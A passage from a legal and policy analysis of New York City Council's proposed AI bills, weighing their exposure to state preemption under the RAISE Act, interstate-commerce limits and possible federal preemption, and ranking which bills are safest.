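The city would still probably win, mainly because the legislature did not expressly bar local rules in the RAISE Act, although it has done so elsewhere in the same General Business Law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 631* reproduces a clause from the state's health club law under which any local law that isn't identical to the state's has "no force and effect". California's SB 53 also bars cities from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but New York left out that restriction when it borrowed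 SB 53's wording.

A company's best reply would be that the city may not restore what the state rejected in the RAISE Act. State lawmakers dropped a yearly independent audit from the act in 2025 and a ban on unreasonably risky releases in 2026. A judge might give this argument some weight, but lawmakers drop provisions for many reasons, and cutting a duty from a state law does not by itself forbid cities to impose it.

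The company could also claim a direct conflict. Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, a large developer may not deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A developer that has filed one might argue that the state has permitted it to deploy, much as state law let cabaret customers stay until 4:30. But the state requires the filing without guaranteeing that a developer can deploy once it has filed. Similarly, a restaurant company files papers with the state before it opens but still needs a permit from the city's health department.

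If a court decided that the state had taken over a field, the effect on city law would depend on how broadly the court defined that field. If the field were "artificial intelligence", state law would displace the whole validation bill and perhaps Local Law 144 too. That definition seems implausible, since the RAISE Act does not deal with most AI products. If the field were "catastrophic risks from frontier models", the city could still require a bias test for software that screens tenants.

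New state laws could weaken the city's position. Senator Gounardes's verification bill, printed by the New York State Senate in May 2026, would have the state accredit verifiers and decide how much access they get. That would make the state's scheme more detailed, though the bill has no clause displacing local laws. Gonzalez wrote in *New York still needs more AI regulation* (October 2026) that bills on chatbots and data centers had passed the legislature and awaited Governor Hochul's decision. If Hochul signs the chatbot bill, the Council's lawyers will need to compare it with Intro 2599 line by line.

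The state's view could also influence a court. Attorney General Letitia James filed a brief supporting the city in *Glen Oaks*. Her office will enforce the RAISE Act, so a court would take a similar brief in an AI case seriously, but she might not want a second regulator.

### Rights to sue that the city creates

A company facing a lawsuit under Intro 2600 might argue that only the state can create a right to sue. New York courts have rejected that argument before. In a 1994 ruling excerpted on the case-law site Leagle, an appeals court held that the city could let victims of discrimination sue for punitive damages and that doing so was consistent with the state's human rights law.

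The Council has to create the right to sue clearly. In a 2026 case published by the New York State courts, a plaintiff accused Airbnb of breaking Local Law 18, the city's registration law for short-term rentals. The judge agreed with Airbnb that the law gives private people no right to sue. Intro 2600 avoids this problem if its text matches AlleyWatch's description, but a resident probably could not sue over a missing validation under Intro 2602 unless the Council added that right.

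The Second Circuit case *Parker v. Alexander* (2026) involved a harder dispute, over the city's law on gender-motivated violence. Angelica Parker sued three brothers in June 2024 over an alleged sexual assault in 2012. The city law normally gives victims seven years to sue, but the Council had opened a window from March 2023 to March 2025 for filing older claims. The state had opened two windows of its own for victims of sexual offenses, and both had closed by the time Parker sued. The brothers argued that the state's windows displaced the city's.

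Two federal trial judges answered this question in opposite ways. In January 2026 a state judge also ruled for a plaintiff, according to *Court Ruling Supports Denial of Dismissal Where Defendants Rely on Preemption Theory*, a notice from Wigdor, the law firm that represents Parker. In March the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, sent the question to the state's Court of Appeals. The Second Circuit judges thought both sides had forceful arguments, although one wrote separately that "the question practically answers itself".

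Without waiting for the courts, the Council voted on January 29 to override former Mayor Eric Adams's veto of a bill reopening older claims, according to C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims.

Intro 2600 looks safer than the city's window for old claims, because the state had already set deadlines for much the same lawsuits in *Parker*, while no state law sets rules for suits by victims of jailbroken AI. A company could argue that the RAISE Act shows a preference for public enforcement because it does not let individuals sue over violations, but that limit applies only to the act's own duties. The defrauded teacher in Queens would be suing over a separate duty to maintain reasonable safeguards. The Council should avoid letting plaintiffs win such a case just by proving a RAISE Act violation, because that would come close to creating the right to sue that the legislature left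 out.

### Selling in New York from somewhere else

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. Courts have long inferred that states and cities may not obstruct that commerce too much, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. The main modern case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of very tightly confined pigs.

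California raises few pigs, so nearly all the farms that had to change were elsewhere. Pork producers said they could not easily raise pigs separately for California, because they cut up each animal and sell the pieces in many states. They argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. None of the nine justices accepted that a law is automatically invalid because it has large practical effects outside the state. A company that chooses to sell in a state normally has to follow that state's rules for the product.

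This helps the city considerably. If a developer in San Francisco runs a model on servers in Oregon and sells access to a shoe store in Queens, Intro 2602 would apply to that sale, even if complying meant changing the model for every customer. AlleyWatch asks where such activity "occurs" when a company builds a model in one state, trains it in another and hosts it in a third. After *Ross* the city can answer that it is regulating the sale, wherever the servers are. The city could not regulate the same developer's sale to a shop in Ohio.

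The other limits are harder to satisfy. A law that favors local businesses is nearly always invalid. In *Dean Milk v. Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court struck down a ban in Madison, Wisconsin, on selling milk as pasteurized unless a plant within five miles of the city center had processed it. Intro 2602 apparently treats a Manhattan start-up and a California lab alike. But if Cyber Command accepted only validators with offices in New York City, it would be favoring local businesses, as Madison did.

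Courts can strike down even a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They call this the *Pike* test, after a 1970 case. The justices in *Ross* divided over it. Four would have let the pork producers try to prove their case under the test. A fifth, Amy Coney Barrett, agreed that the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden but did not think a judge could weigh it against California's moral objection to the treatment of pigs.

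Courts may find AI safety easier to weigh than animal welfare, because the losses from stolen money and stolen medical records can be measured. A judge who thought the law's benefits and burdens could be compared might find that validation prevents serious harm, or that it delays thousands of harmless products for very little gain. The Council should collect evidence of local harm before it votes. A narrower bill would also help the city's case, since validating a tool that sorts invoices has little benefit.

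Companies would probably also rely on older internet cases. In 1997 a federal judge in Manhattan blocked a New York law on online material harmful to minors, partly because website operators could not keep New Yorkers out. In 2003 the Second Circuit reached a similar conclusion about a Vermont law. *Ross* undercuts some of this reasoning, and companies have become better at locating their users. But they still make mistakes, especially near a city's border. If a developer can't reliably tell users in Manhattan from users in Jersey City, it may have to apply New York City's rule to both.

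The Council could reduce this problem by basing the duty on the customer's billing address or place of business, so that the applicable law would not change when a commuter opens a chatbot on a train from New Jersey. Council members should also be careful how they describe their aims. A company could use Gioino's report that Menin does not intend the legislation to stay within the city limits to help prove that the city wants to regulate the whole country.

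### The federal threat

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws, sponsored by Senator Ted Cruz, from a larger bill. The House's version had also barred local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI, so it could have suspended Local Law 144. The vote doesn't stop Congress from passing another ban. If Congress displaces state AI laws, it will almost certainly displace city laws too, because courts apply the same test to both.

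President Trump then set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. He can't cancel a state or city law by executive order, so the task force has to convince a judge that the law is invalid. Congress has not passed a general law on AI model safety that Intro 2602 could contradict, so the task force's best argument against the city would probably be that the measure interferes with interstate commerce.

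Colorado was its first target. The state's 2024 law required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to Gioino, Colorado "gutted" the law five weeks after the federal suit began. That was too soon for the retreat to reveal much about the strength of the government's case. Colorado's governor had signed the law with reservations and lawmakers had already delayed it, so the suit may have ended a debate that the law's supporters were already losing.

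A lawsuit can still succeed by making a law expensive to defend. New York City might keep defending a law longer than Colorado did, because it has a large legal department and defended Local Law 97 through three levels of state courts.

Congress could limit the city's power to regulate AI more than the task force could. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. If Congress enacted it in 2027, the preemption would last until 2030, after the current Council's session ends.

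The draft could displace part of Intro 2602, even though the bill regulates marketing, sale and deployment. Validators would have to assess data quality, which for a large model probably means looking at the training data. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would displace a California law that only requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A company could fairly argue that New York's check is at least as intrusive. It might make the same argument about the kill switch if compliance meant redesigning the model, though requiring a control that cuts off customers' access looks more like regulating deployment.

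The same document says the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call notes that the draft does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. In either case, the city is unlikely to have an enforcement role.

In return, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, and violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the minimum set by current state laws into a "federal ceiling". According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, groups representing industry, civil society and labor had all come out against the draft by mid-June, but it was still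 the best chance yet for significant federal action.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, so a blanket ban on state and local AI laws now looks less likely. A narrower ban could still pass, because several Democrats helped release the June draft and any AI law will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. He might accept tougher federal rules if they displaced state ones. By September even Cruz had joined Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a safety bill. The greater danger for the Council is now a national compromise that covers the largest developers and removes the city's power over them, rather than a ban that leaves AI unregulated.

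### Should each city write its own rules?

The legal questions don't settle whether city rules are a good idea. Tomkowitz warns on behalf of the Chamber of Commerce that the package could create conflicting obligations and add to confusion across the New York, New Jersey and Connecticut area. He cites a Chamber survey in which a majority of New York small businesses worried about a patchwork of state AI and privacy laws. That result doesn't measure what a patchwork would cost them, but the underlying problem is real. AlleyWatch gives the hypothetical example of Chicago, Boston and Austin each writing a different rule for the same model.

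If 20 cities each required their own $60,000 validation, a company would pay $1.2 million to sell one product in all of them. It would pay $60,000 if the cities accepted one another's reports. Contradictory rules would be worse. If one city required companies to keep an AI agent's logs for a year and another required them to delete the logs after 30 days, no single system could comply with both. New York could avoid much of this by accepting any validation that meets a published standard, wherever the company had it done. Tomkowitz also wants the city to recognize existing rules in heavily regulated industries, which would spare a bank or hospital from proving the same thing twice.

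Companies sometimes withhold products because of local rules. Sony has kept its robot dog, Aibo, out of Illinois because of the state's biometric law, and Google did the same with a feature that matched selfies with paintings. Both companies kept selling their main products there. New York City has more than eight million residents and some of the world's largest banks, so a leading developer would probably comply with demanding rules rather than leave the market. Residents would be more likely to lose niche tools from small firms and experimental features from large ones.

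But national rules have often started in cities. Two years after New York's 2008 calorie rule, Congress adopted a similar one for large chains nationwide. The restaurant industry came to support a national rule because it disliked having a different one in every city. The example also supports Tomkowitz's preference for consistency, since Congress stopped cities from imposing different labels on the same chains. If Intro 2602 works the same way, it will succeed by leading to a national law that replaces it.

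The city has also passed laws to make up for missing federal protections. When the Supreme Court struck down a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence in 2000, the Council created a local one within months. Menin's argument about federal inaction on AI uses the same reasoning, but in the 2000 case the Court had explicitly left the matter to states and local governments.

Passing a law first does not ensure that other governments will copy it. The New York City Public Advocate describes Local Law 144 as the first of its kind in the nation, but Illinois and Colorado chose different designs when they regulated AI in hiring. Legislators elsewhere have little reason to copy a law that lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Other governments are more likely to adopt a validation rule that covers 50 high-risk products, with published results, than one that covers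 every email program and falls years behind.

City rules make the most sense when the harm is local and visible to officials, as with a landlord's screening software or a shop's customer service bot. The case is weaker for frontier models, which behave the same way everywhere and few people know how to test. One good national test would be better than 20 city ones, but no such test is required now, and dangerous models could reach the market before Congress acts. A temporary city rule that ends when an equivalent state or federal test begins would remove much of the objection to city testing.

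### The safest and most exposed bills

The city's legal power is strongest when it manages its own agencies or buys goods and services. The limits on obstructing interstate commerce mostly do not apply to a government acting as a customer. In 1983 the Supreme Court let Boston require that city residents make up half the workforce on construction projects it paid for. A contractor that objects to Intro 2601's reporting rule can choose not to work for the city.

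State law still restricts what the city can demand of contractors. In *Council of the City of New York v. Bloomberg* (2006), the Court of Appeals struck down a city law requiring contractors to give employees' domestic partners the same benefits as spouses. State law generally makes the city award contracts to the lowest responsible bidder, and the judges thought the Council was using contracts to pursue a separate social policy. A duty to report an AI break-in that affects city data would be easier to defend than a duty to report every incident anywhere in the world, because it relates much more closely to the quality of what the city is buying.

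| Bill | Legal position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning, agency workforce reports | Very safe | The city is running its own government |
| Contractor incident reports | Safe if tied to city work | The city is acting as a customer |
| Whistleblower protection | Fairly safe for people who work in the city | State employment law already coexists with local rules, but the city's reach over workers elsewhere is doubtful |
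| Whistleblower payments | Fairly safe | The city is sharing its own fines, though it needs a valid rule to fine anyone under |
| Disclosure and chatbots | Fairly safe | Consumer protection is familiar city work; free speech and a new state chatbot law could cause trouble |
| Deepfakes | Depends on the wording | Free-speech limits |
| Right to sue | Moderately exposed | Courts have accepted city-created rights, but *Parker* shows how they can collide with state law |
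| Validation and kill switch | Most exposed | It blocks sales, reaches companies everywhere and overlaps most with what Congress may regulate |

The Council took a similar legal risk this autumn when it passed Menin's ban on personalized prices, known as surveillance pricing. Tissera (2026) reports in *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council* that Menin rejected objections from companies such as Uber. State law requires only a notice on such prices. If a company sues, it could argue that the state allows what the city has banned, and the city could reply that regulating a practice is different from specifically permitting it. A ruling on that argument would help indicate how Intro 2602 might fare beside the RAISE Act.

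The Council could make Intro 2602 easier to defend by drafting the assessment, the sales ban and the kill switch as separate duties and adding a clause under which the others stay in force if a court strikes one down. Even if a company then defeated the sales ban in court, it might still have to let a validator examine its model and publish the results.
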